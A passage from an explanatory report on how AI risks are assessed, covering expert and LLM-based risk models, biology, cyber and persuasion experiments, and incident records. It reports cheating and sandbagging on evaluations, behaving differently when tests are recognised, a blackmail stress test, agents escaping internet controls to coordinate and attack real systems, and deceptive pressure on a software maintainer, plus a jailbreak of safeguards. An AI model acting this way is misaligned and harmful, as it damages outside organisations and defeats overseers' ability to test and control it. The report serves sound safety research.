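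(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

which here is about $1.87 million. Expected harm with AI then becomes $121 million, nearly twice as much, although the expert's best guess has not changed.

Murray and colleagues give "90% confident that the expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion" as an example of a conclusion the method could support. This describes average damage, but is easy to misread as a 90 per cent chance that next year's damage will exceed $1 billion. That chance could be lower, because a few very large attacks can pull the average above the damage in most years. They acknowledge that their method probably underestimates heavy-tailed risks, and recommend modelling extreme events separately.

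### Language models as stand-in experts

Collecting estimates from human experts is slow. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, each expert had to give 50 sets of estimates (ten factors at five levels of capability) and then do a second round. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For the other eight scenarios, the team asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five imaginary specialists, each with a detailed professional background. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible ones.

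The team compared the language model's estimates with the human ones on the ransomware scenario. The model's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average and never more than 15 per cent away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage from an attack, were up to 70 per cent lower. Because the estimates are multiplied together, these gaps compound. If the estimates of actors, attempts and damage were all 70 per cent too low, the total would be too low by a factor of 37. In practice, the humans' estimate of the overall uplift was sometimes more than ten times the language model's.

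Claude also sometimes estimated less risk from an AI model that could solve harder tasks, although it had been told that this model could solve all the easier ones too. The humans also made mistakes. One estimated a figure for attacks with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of capability. Nobody knows the right answers, so the comparison shows only how closely Claude's estimates match those of nine volunteers.

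In another test, Claude gave similar estimates whether it started from Cybench or BountyBench results, with an average gap of 3.6 percentage points or less. This shows that its answers are consistent, though they could still be wrong. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* were interested in language models as a cheap substitute for scarce experts, but the paper also warns that this would be circular, because a language model would be estimating how dangerous language models are. A more capable model might also recognise what the estimate is for and slant its answer.

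### What the cyber models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, estimated risk was above the baseline with the AI available in October 2025, when the team ran its final simulations. It was higher still with an AI able to solve every task in the two benchmarks. Phishing by amateurs, in which attackers trick people with fake messages, showed the largest uplift from the AI available at the time, but AI did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones, or the reverse. No single factor drove the uplift across all the scenarios, and the number of attempts per actor was not the largest contributor in any of them.

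In the other two scenarios, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large firms, AI lowered the modelled risk. Claude's stated reason was that current tools would slow skilled attackers down or mislead them. But Murray and colleagues also attribute the reduction to Claude often replacing long-tailed baseline estimates with narrower, more symmetrical ranges, which lowered the average. At least part of the apparent reduction is therefore an artefact of how Claude set the ranges.

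The team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions and suggests using the results to set priorities, but even that needs some caution. If Claude's estimates are too low for quantities but about right for probabilities, they will attribute too much of the uplift to the chance of success and too little to the number of actors and attempts. Such a bias would produce the team's finding that attempts were never the main factor. Repeating the exercise with human experts on a second scenario would be worthwhile before defenders rely on the rankings. The results for "current" AI also describe models that are now a year old.

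### Other ways to build the model

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, ask assessors for less precision. Probabilistic risk assessment is the engineers' name for the tradition that began with the reactor study. In this version, assessors look for hazards by going through an AI system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, what its surroundings allow it to do, and the areas of life it could affect. They trace paths forwards from the system and backwards from the harm, and a workbook guides them through the process. For likelihood, the suggested formula is

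P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

With invented values of 50, 10 and 2 per cent, this gives one in 1,000. The assessor then reports a band of odds rather than the figure itself, and combines that band with a severity level to get one of ten risk levels.

Broad bands express such rough knowledge more honestly, but they don't remove the errors. If each of the three factors is estimated at three times its true value, the result is 27 times too high, which is more than the width of a tenfold band. The search for hazards is more systematic than SaferAI's selection of nine scenarios, although Murray and colleagues object that it can produce an overwhelming number of hazards.

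*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), from a group at the University of California, Berkeley, starts from the decision a causal model has to support. It examines the cyber thresholds at which AI companies promise extra safeguards. Most are yes-or-no tests with vague terms such as "meaningful uplift" and no probabilities. Among the few exceptions, Magic, a company that develops AI for programming, set its threshold at a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks, and OpenAI once proposed a doubling of attackers' productivity but later dropped the figure. By contrast, US aviation rules require that failures which would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

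Jackson and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks to set and monitor such thresholds. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node represents something uncertain, such as whether a model can find software flaws unaided, and each arrow shows that one node affects the probability of another. New evidence about one node also changes the probabilities of the others.

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model has a dangerous skill. The probability of a serious attack in the next year is 5 per cent if the model has the skill and 1 per cent if it doesn't, so the overall probability is 1.8 per cent. The model then passes a test that 90 per cent of skilled models and 10 per cent of unskilled ones would pass. The chance that it has the skill rises to 69 per cent, and the probability of a serious attack to about 3.8 per cent. If regulators had set a limit of 3 per cent, the test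 result would put the model over it. The calculation also works in reverse. If an attack happened before anyone had run the test, the chance that the model had the skill would rise from 20 to 56 per cent.

SaferAI and the Berkeley group both build their models as Bayesian networks, so the two approaches have a lot in common. SaferAI follows one attack from start to finish, while the Berkeley group wants to represent the wider conditions, including defences, that make attacks more or less dangerous. The approaches differ less in the data they need than they seem to. Jackson and colleagues say that Monte Carlo simulation typically needs historical data, but SaferAI runs its simulations on expert estimates.

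Large networks quickly become impractical. A node with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 probabilities, one for each combination, and a node with ten needs 1,024. Standard networks also can't contain loops, such as attacks that prompt better defences, which then change the attacks. Nor can a network be used to determine where the limit should be. Jackson and colleagues call this a societal question rather than a statistical one, and point out that most people exposed to cyber risks from AI are not the ones who decide on them.

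For biological risk, the closest equivalent is Luca Righetti's 2025 report, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. According to Murray and colleagues, it starts from a hypothetical test result, for example that AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science undergraduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza. It then estimates how much more likely an epidemic started by a lone terrorist would become. Righetti has also written about AI-enabled computer worms with John Halstead.

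How much a ten-point rise increases risk depends on the starting share. A rise from 1 to 11 per cent means eleven times as many students can make the virus, while a rise from 40 to 50 per cent increases the number by only a quarter.

### What the models leave out

The workshop paper, published in September 2026, draws on discussions among 22 experts. Its authors include people who developed SaferAI's method, the Berkeley group's proposal and the framework for probabilistic risk assessment, so supporters of risk modelling accept the problems it lists.

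Missing scenarios are the most obvious problem. Nine scenarios cover only part of the possible harm from cyber-attacks, and participants suggested that many current risk models give lower bounds on total risk. A lower bound can help a regulator compare safeguards, but it can't show that an AI model is safe to release.

SaferAI's figures may not be lower bounds, however, even for the scenarios they cover. The cyber models assume that developers' safeguards never restrict attackers' use of AI and that defenders do not adopt new measures. Both assumptions raise the estimates, while the missing scenarios and the neglected tail lower the total, and nobody has worked out which effect is larger.

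New kinds of attack are even harder to quantify. If hobbyists have never attacked the control systems of a uranium plant, the baseline number of attempts is zero, and multiplying it by any uplift still gives zero. An analyst instead has to estimate the absolute number of future attacks.

Dependence between factors can also distort the total. SaferAI's experts partly address this by estimating each step on the assumption that the previous one succeeded. But the models do not link the chance of success to the number of actors, although easier attacks would probably attract more criminals. Suppose AI is equally likely to double the number of actors, the number of attempts and the success rate all together, or to leave all three unchanged. Each factor is then multiplied by 1.5 on average, and multiplying these averages gives an uplift of about 3.4. The true average uplift is 4.5, because harm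 is equally likely to rise eightfold or stay the same.

Modelling every link between factors would require far more estimates. Going from five factors to ten raises the number of possible pairwise correlations from ten to 45. A simpler model may be more reliable when the data are poor, and workshop participants doubted that current data justify very detailed models.

Attackers and defenders also keep adapting, both during an attack that lasts for days and from one month to the next. The ransomware group Cl0p, for example, used to encrypt and steal its victims' data, but now increasingly just steals it. A model built around the old practice would include a step that many attacks now skip. Analysts can add such changes to a model, which requires yet more uncertain numbers, or they can rebuild it often. Participants worried that the field has too few resources to keep up.

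The hardest problem is checking the results, since there are no past AI catastrophes to compare them with. Modellers can test whether small changes in the inputs alter the conclusions, or whether several models produce the same best safeguard even when their estimates of harm differ. A model that passes these tests can still be wrong, and models that rely on the same few experts may all contain the same mistake.

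Evidence about individual steps would help more. SaferAI hopes to predict the results of trials and compare its predictions with what happens. Reports of real attacks are another possible check, but AI capabilities and attackers' habits are changing at the same time, so it is hard to tell what caused a rise in attacks. As criminals start using AI routinely, it will also get harder to observe what the risk would have been without it.

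These difficulties all concern cyber-attacks, which are probably the easiest case. Murray and colleagues believe that the method also works for the Code's other three specified risks, but they have tested it in depth only on cyber-attacks. Biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control have no equivalent of the MITRE catalogue, and loss of control also has no meaningful baseline without AI.

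The method fits gradual harms worst. If AI slowly reduces the demand for office workers, there are no attackers to count and no attempts that succeed or fail. The damage depends on how employers, workers and governments respond to one another over many years, a feedback loop that a standard network can't represent. Murray and colleagues don't claim that their method applies to labour market disruption, and the workshop paper doesn't cover it. An economic model that tracks employment and wages over time would be a better starting point than a tree of events.

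### Why explicit assumptions still help

Supporters of these models argue that explicit assumptions are valuable even when the total is unreliable, because other people can check and correct them. If two officials put the annual harm from an attack at $20 million and $65 million, they may learn little by arguing about the totals. If both write down their factors, they may find that most of the gap comes from different views about the success rate, which an experiment might help to settle. Murray and colleagues give this as a main reason for publishing numbers they do not want anyone to use directly.

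This is a good argument for building such models, but it doesn't justify trusting the total. The argument also holds only if someone maintains the model. Workshop participants wanted modellers to record every assumption in a register, with supporting evidence and a confidence level, and to update the causal model when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI model or the discovery of a new kind of attack.

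Some estimates are specific enough that later evidence could show them to be wrong. One of SaferAI's models predicts that once AI can solve all the tasks in BountyBench, criminal groups will each carry out substantially more attacks that both encrypt and steal data. Murray and colleagues expect the rise to be large enough for companies that track cyber-attacks to notice. If those companies see no rise after AI reaches that level, the team will have good reason to revise its estimate of how much AI helps these groups.

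## Experiments on what AI systems can do and how much they help people

Some of the numbers in a causal model can come from experiments instead of expert opinion. Testers can check whether an AI model answers virology questions, breaks into a practice network or changes people's minds. A high score shows that the AI model has a skill, but showing that the skill could plausibly lead to large-scale harm takes several more steps.

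### From a test result to a plausible harm

Even if a model can break into a simulated company network, a wave of real break-ins is plausible only if several other conditions hold. The skill must carry over to real networks, and attackers must be able to use the model. Developers of closed models, which run only on servers they control, can filter requests and ban accounts, but anyone can download an open-weight model, and users can often remove its safeguards. Attackers also need whatever the model doesn't supply, such as a way into the network or a way to collect a ransom. Finally, the victims' defences must fail often enough and badly enough for the damage to count as systemic.

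Capability tests mostly measure a model's skill, and testers often remove other obstacles on purpose. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has run cyber tests with internet access and with the developers' filters switched off. This is a sensible way to find out what a model can do, but it doesn't show how easily a member of the public could get the same help.

How much a new skill matters depends on which obstacles remain. Murray and colleagues describe a study of cyber-attacks that looked for bottlenecks, meaning steps that take at least 10 per cent of an attack's resources, and measured how much AI reduced the resources those steps needed. A model that speeds up only the other steps changes little. But two skills that seem harmless when tested separately may be dangerous in combination.

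A failed test can be more informative than a passed one. If a model cannot do something that an attack requires, the attack will not work with that model. When a model passes, all the other obstacles to the attack remain. But a failure is informative only if the testers tried hard to get the best performance out of the model.

Three kinds of experiment are common. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks scored the same way for every model. In a simulated task, the model acts over many steps in an imitation of a real setting. A randomised uplift trial randomly gives some people access to AI and others none, then compares what the two groups achieve. Only the trial directly measures how much AI helps people, because benchmarks and simulations usually leave out the people the AI is supposed to help. However, a trial with few participants can miss large effects.

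### Biology: 153 novices in a laboratory

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the best models already outperform experts with PhDs on written tests of biology, including open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) examined whether such models also help beginners do the practical work. Forecasters had tried to predict the result of this trial.

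Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading LLMs from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety filters. They attempted five tasks that together represent the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether they completed the three core tasks. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used an LLM.

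Four people with LLMs (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five without (6.6 per cent). Two more successes in the LLM group would have reversed the order. The 95 per cent interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with LLMs either cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without LLMs and 40 per cent with them. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised completion from 6.6 to about 12 per cent.

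The researchers also pooled the five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. It estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 per cent probability that they helped at all. The interval includes both no effect (1) and a doubling, so the trial doesn't prove that LLMs helped or rule out an effect large enough to matter when estimating the risk of an epidemic. It does count against the idea that mid-2025 LLMs made novices five or ten times as likely to succeed at this kind of work.

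Other results also suggested a modest benefit. Of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by more people in the LLM group than in the other group. On one task, growing human cells, 69 per cent of the LLM group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the other group. But on another task, the models often recommended the wrong materials. Participants who used LLMs more did not do better on the cell task, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Much laboratory work depends on manual skill, which is easier to learn from a video than from text. Beginners may also miss a wrong answer that an expert would catch.

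Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project, so the trial left out some of the largest obstacles a real attacker would face. It also tested only novices. A trained biologist might benefit more from an LLM, or might hardly need one. The models used in the trial are now more than a year old, and no comparable trial with 2026 models appears to have been published, so the best experimental evidence on this risk concerns models that people have largely stopped using.

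### Cyber: a simulated attack in 32 steps

AISI's best-known cyber test is a simulated company network of about 20 computers, called The Last Ones. An AI agent starts inside the network and has to complete 32 steps, ending with the theft of data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The results below come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* and a later post, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

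| Model | Attempts that completed all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (first version tested) | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (later version) | 6 of 10 |

The average number of steps completed shows progress that counting only full successes would miss. Opus 4.6 never finished but completed 16 steps on average, compared with 22 for the first version of Mythos Preview. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls, reports that the best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best model eighteen months earlier.

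Ten attempts are too few to rank the models that finished, since three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. It is much more certain that some models can now carry out the whole simulated attack, which none had done before Mythos Preview.

An attacker may not need a high success rate. If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance and the attempts are independent, five attempts give an 83 per cent chance of at least one success. A full-length attempt with Opus 4.6 cost only about $85. On a real network, however, a failed attempt may alert someone who can block the next one.

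The simulation has no active defenders and no software to detect intruders, and the agent is not penalized for actions that would set off alarms in a real network. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access, and that its ability to attack well-defended ones is unknown.

Results are more mixed in tests that include defences. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a paper from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, found that AI systems could exploit real software flaws and get past some defences on individual machines. But the systems also overlooked ways in, performed very differently from one run to the next and left warning signs. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reported that OpenAI's newest model succeeded in every attempt at the company's simple network-attack tasks but only 52 per cent of the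 time at evading detection. Irregular judged that attackers could use the model to do meaningful damage to real systems, though the model had no success against fully hardened targets.

The best open-weight models are also catching up with the best closed ones on cyber tasks. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, they trail by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, got about as far in the 32-step attack as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, an open-weight model would match it between August and November. AISI warns against assuming this, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance.

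*Sovereign by necessity?* claims that break-ins of this kind are already possible with models beyond a small set of closed ones. AISI's results don't support this for open-weight models, since neither GLM-5.2 nor DeepSeek V4-Pro came close to finishing, although a newer open-weight model might.

Safeguards on closed models can also be bypassed. AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak (a way of wording requests to get around a model's safeguards) that worked on every malicious cyber request it tried with GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but AISI could not check the final version. OpenAI says in *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* that this newer model is significantly harder to jailbreak, based on its own tests and those of outside testers.

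### Manipulation: winning an argument and changing a society

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people exchanged messages with an AI or human persuader, without knowing which. In three of the experiments, the persuader argued for a position on UK policy. The researchers measured how far people's agreement moved on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had chatted about a non-political topic.

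| Persuader | Average shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 13 to 14 |

All the human debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, had hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. During the coaching, they could question the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place.

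The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted well how persuasive it was, whether or not the claims were true, and people mostly couldn't tell which were false. This raises a concern about deception, because an AI system that makes up facts might be just as persuasive.

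In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

When the researchers contacted people again 5 to 10 months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. By then, the AI's effect on donations had also disappeared.

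The Code of Practice addresses the risk of AI distorting the beliefs of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. If a campaign persuaded 5 per cent of a country's adults to hold such a conversation, and the effect were the same as in the experiments, average opinion across the whole population would move by about 0.6 points at first and 0.1 points some months later. This could still matter in a very close vote soon afterwards. The effects of repeated conversations might add up, but nobody has tested whether they do.

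Even 5 per cent may be too high. The participants were paid volunteers, and the policy conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, far longer than most people would spend with an unknown political messenger. Opponents can use the same AI, and their efforts may partly cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that in mass persuasion, the number of people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is. Their experiments provide strong evidence that AI can replace skilled persuaders in text conversations, but showing that it could cause large-scale political harm requires further evidence about reach. None of the experiments tested ministers, judges or others who make high-stakes decisions.

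### Loss of control: abilities and tendencies

When people misuse AI, the motive is theirs, but a loss of control requires the model itself to act against the wishes of the people in charge. To assess the risk of losing control, testers therefore need to know what a model tends to do as well as what it can do.

The abilities are easier to test. AISI has published separate benchmarks that test whether a model can copy itself to other computers and whether it can break out of a sandbox, the isolated environment in which testers run it. It has also compared ten ways of detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it could. Each of these studies covers only one part of a risk. For example, a model that can copy itself would still need computers to run on and would have to avoid the people trying to shut it down.

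Some of the clearest evidence on models' tendencies comes from tests meant to measure something else. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model examined sometimes tried to break the rules of a cyber test without being prompted to, for example by searching the internet for the solution or attacking a system outside the exercise. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate at 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. More capable models did not cheat more often, which suggests to AISI that training details matter. When asked afterwards, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

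Cheating also inflates capability scores, because a model that finds the answer online appears to have solved the problem. AISI reads the records of its published tests by hand to rule this out, but it accepts that more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to spot. CAISI, its American counterpart, has also found models cheating in its own tests.

Taking a shortcut in a test is much less serious than acting in ways that people cannot stop, but more serious behaviour has also appeared in simulations. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people then install. During tests, some agents have also taken unauthorised action against real organisations, which is a different kind of evidence from behaviour in a simulation.

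An experiment in an artificial setting can show that a behaviour is possible, but it cannot be used to estimate how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use, where it may be very rare. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, models blackmailed a fictional executive who planned to replace them. Aengus Lynch, one of the researchers, told Transformer for its article *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* that the team kept closing off the model's other options until the harmful one looked best. He added that the model could still have accepted being replaced. His colleague Evan Hubinger said the team had been open about this being a stress test.

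The opposite problem arises when a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better than it otherwise would. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found signs that GPT-6 Astra recognised a test in 41.1 per cent of samples when the model was set to reason at length, according to the news site Forkast. The true share could be higher, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Disguising a test is difficult. When AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, the agent worked out the institute's name and inferred the identity of one of its staff, despite countermeasures.

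How much this matters depends on which tests the model recognises. Suppose it misbehaves in 1 per cent of situations it believes are real and never in situations it believes are tests. If it recognises a random 41 per cent of tests, testers will see a rate of about 0.6 per cent, which is not far from the true rate. But if it recognises 99 per cent of the tests that tempt it to misbehave, they will see a rate of 0.01 per cent on those tests, which is a hundred times too low. The published percentage doesn't show which of these cases is closer to the truth, or whether recognising tests changed the model's behaviour at all.

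Even if a model does not recognise that it is being tested, passing every test proves little about rare failures. If 1,000 tests produce no failures, the formula for quiet years gives an upper bound of 0.3 per cent on the failure rate. A model that handles 10 million tasks a day could therefore still fail up to 30,000 times a day. A correction to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

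Developers sometimes rely instead on comparison with a model they have already assessed. Anthropic had judged Claude Fable 5 to pose very low alignment risk (the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions). Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that the model is no more capable overall than Fable 5 and shows no new worrying alignment properties. This comparison is a reasonable way to save work, but any mistake in the assessment of Fable 5 carries over to Opus 5.

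### How much effort testers allow

A low score may mean only that the testers stopped too early. AI agents read and write text in short pieces called tokens, and testers usually cap the number to save money. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed AISI's 32-step attack with a limit below 30 million tokens. The attempts in the table above had up to 100 million, and AISI thinks that some models would have gone further with more. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes how testers can score partial progress through nine milestones along the way, which shows whether a model was still advancing when it reached its token limit.

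The cap on the number of tokens a model can use can greatly change the conclusion. AISI estimates the length of the longest cyber tasks that the best models complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from about 2 hours to 14 hours. The larger figure is partly an extrapolation, because AISI had earlier given the length of the longest task in the set as 12 hours. More tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program. They made little difference on a set of health questions.

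Technical faults also lower scores. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, AISI reviewed 6,390 records of its tests and found refusals and tool errors. A model's refusal to do a dangerous task doesn't show that it can't, and it may succeed if someone gets around the refusal.

A developer who wants a reassuring result could therefore get one by putting little effort into the test. An assessor needs to know the token budget, whether performance was still rising when the test ended, and whether the testers had switched off the safeguards. Without these details, a low score is weak evidence of safety.

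### Ceilings and results that date quickly

METR (2026), a research non-profit that measures AI abilities, also observes that many benchmarks based on human performance become less useful as models improve. Only six tasks in AISI's cyber set take an expert eight hours or more. By May 2026, Mythos Preview had solved all six every time, even with the small budget, and GPT-5.5 had solved five. A perfect score shows only the minimum a model can do, so it can't be used to estimate how much more the model could do. The same limit applies to the Irregular tasks on which GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent.

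Estimates of the speed of progress have also changed quickly. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and the next two leading models exceeded even that trend. The trend also depends on the token budget, and for models released over the past year it is about 60 per cent steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

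At the end of March 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wrote that no public model had yet completed the 32-step attack. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. AISI first reported that this model had failed a second simulation, based on an industrial control system, but within weeks a newer version completed it in three of ten attempts. A risk assessment that cited the Centre's statement or AISI's first result would soon have been out of date. AISI is now adding active defenders and intrusion detection to its simulations, partly because networks without them have become too easy to distinguish between the strongest models.

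## Incidents and records of real use

Incident records show what AI systems have done outside the artificial settings of tests. One well-documented incident is enough to prove that a pathway to harm exists. Records of many incidents can show how often the early steps on that pathway occur, as long as someone also counts the occasions when those steps could have occurred and didn't. If the counting method stays the same for long enough, the records may also reveal a change in the trend. Most existing records of AI incidents can prove that something is possible, but few are good enough for calculating a rate or a trend.

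### Who keeps the records

The AI Incident Database, a public collection open to submissions from anyone, relies mostly on news reports. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically gathers news articles and uses AI to summarise them. Both therefore depend on what journalists choose to cover. They will miss a fraud that a bank settles quietly, though they will probably include a chatbot that insults a celebrity.

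One event can also appear more than once. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026) is an entry from 30 July, when Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), from 1 September, covers the same breaches and the company's response. Counting entries would give two incidents, counting victims three, and counting test runs six.

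A count of incidents can't show whether AI systems are misbehaving more often unless we also know how much they are used. OraCore's web article *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* describes a study that searched conversations people had posted on X and found 698 credible cases of AI systems scheming or doing something similar. Milli Chronicle (2026), reporting on what appears to be the same study, gives the example of a system that deleted and archived large numbers of emails against explicit instructions. OraCore's headline refers to a fivefold rise in six months. The researchers found that general discussion of AI misbehaviour grew more slowly, so the rise is probably not just due to people talking about the subject more. But if people also gave AI agents five times as many tasks, the rate per task did not change.

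Developers have the best denominators for calculating rates of harm because they can count their users' requests. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a study by OpenAI staff and academic economists, reports about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. If OpenAI had found 180 seriously harmful exchanges in one of those weeks, the rate would have been one per 100 million messages. That rate would include only the harm that OpenAI could recognise from the text, so it would exclude cases where a user takes good advice from a chatbot and misuses it a month later.

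It can also be hard to tell whether AI caused an incident. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that it had been hacked. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July. Without that discovery, the databases might never have linked the attack to OpenAI. The opposite error, attributing harm to AI that it did not cause, is also common. For example, a fraud is AI-assisted if the criminal used a chatbot to tidy up the email, but it might have succeeded just as well without the chatbot.

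AI companies also publish threat reports about misuse they have detected on their own services. These contain details that no journalist could obtain, but each company decides what to look for and what to publish. The reports also can't cover open-weight models run on private computers, because nobody monitors that use. Companies that disclose more also look worse. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions. Of the 24 drawn from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. This probably has more to do with how much Anthropic discloses than with how badly its models behave.

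METR also received two of its cases anonymously from companies in a joint assessment. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, those companies could withdraw at any time and remove non-public information about themselves. They might have refused stricter terms, but METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

### Cyber tests that reached real targets

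In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that AI agents had acted against outside targets during cyber tests. These cases fall between experiments and real use, because testers set the tasks but the systems and people affected were real.

The largest incident was the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was testing its models on a hacking benchmark when agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked.

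In this case, agents found previously unknown flaws in live systems and took full control of a Hugging Face server. This showed that models' hacking skills can carry over to real networks, which simulations had left uncertain. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill, and nobody asked the agents to cooperate or to attack another company. That counts against the view that models behave alarmingly only when researchers design a test to provoke them.

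OpenAI began shutting down the runs once it noticed them, so the case doesn't show that people would be unable to stop such agents. The task was also unusually likely to encourage cheating. Of the benchmark's 898 problems, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93 per cent of the problems agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The outside investigation had limits too. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact their report. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as "often-unreliable".

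OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, its testing partner, had left the connection open.

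The models broke in using basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords. These breaches show that some real networks are easy to break into, though it is still fair to criticise many simulated networks as too easy. The two victims that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything, so neither break-in would have appeared in any database without the company's review.

The breaches are weaker evidence that models act against people's wishes, because the instructions were false. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing malicious code would be wrong on the real internet, but concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. The code ran on 15 real systems. Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that the target was real, while a newer, unreleased model stopped. Anthropic thinks this may show progress but warns that three incidents are not a controlled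 comparison.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber exercise in which agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. As usual in its cyber tests, AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

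Much of the earlier evidence of deception came from fictional scenarios, such as the blackmail experiment. AISI's case shows that a model can attempt sustained deception of real people even when its instructions don't mention deception. AISI calls its evidence mixed on whether the agent understood that these people were real. The most serious attempts failed and AISI found no resulting harm, though it thinks some came close to succeeding.

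### Why 10 in 122 is not a rate for ordinary use

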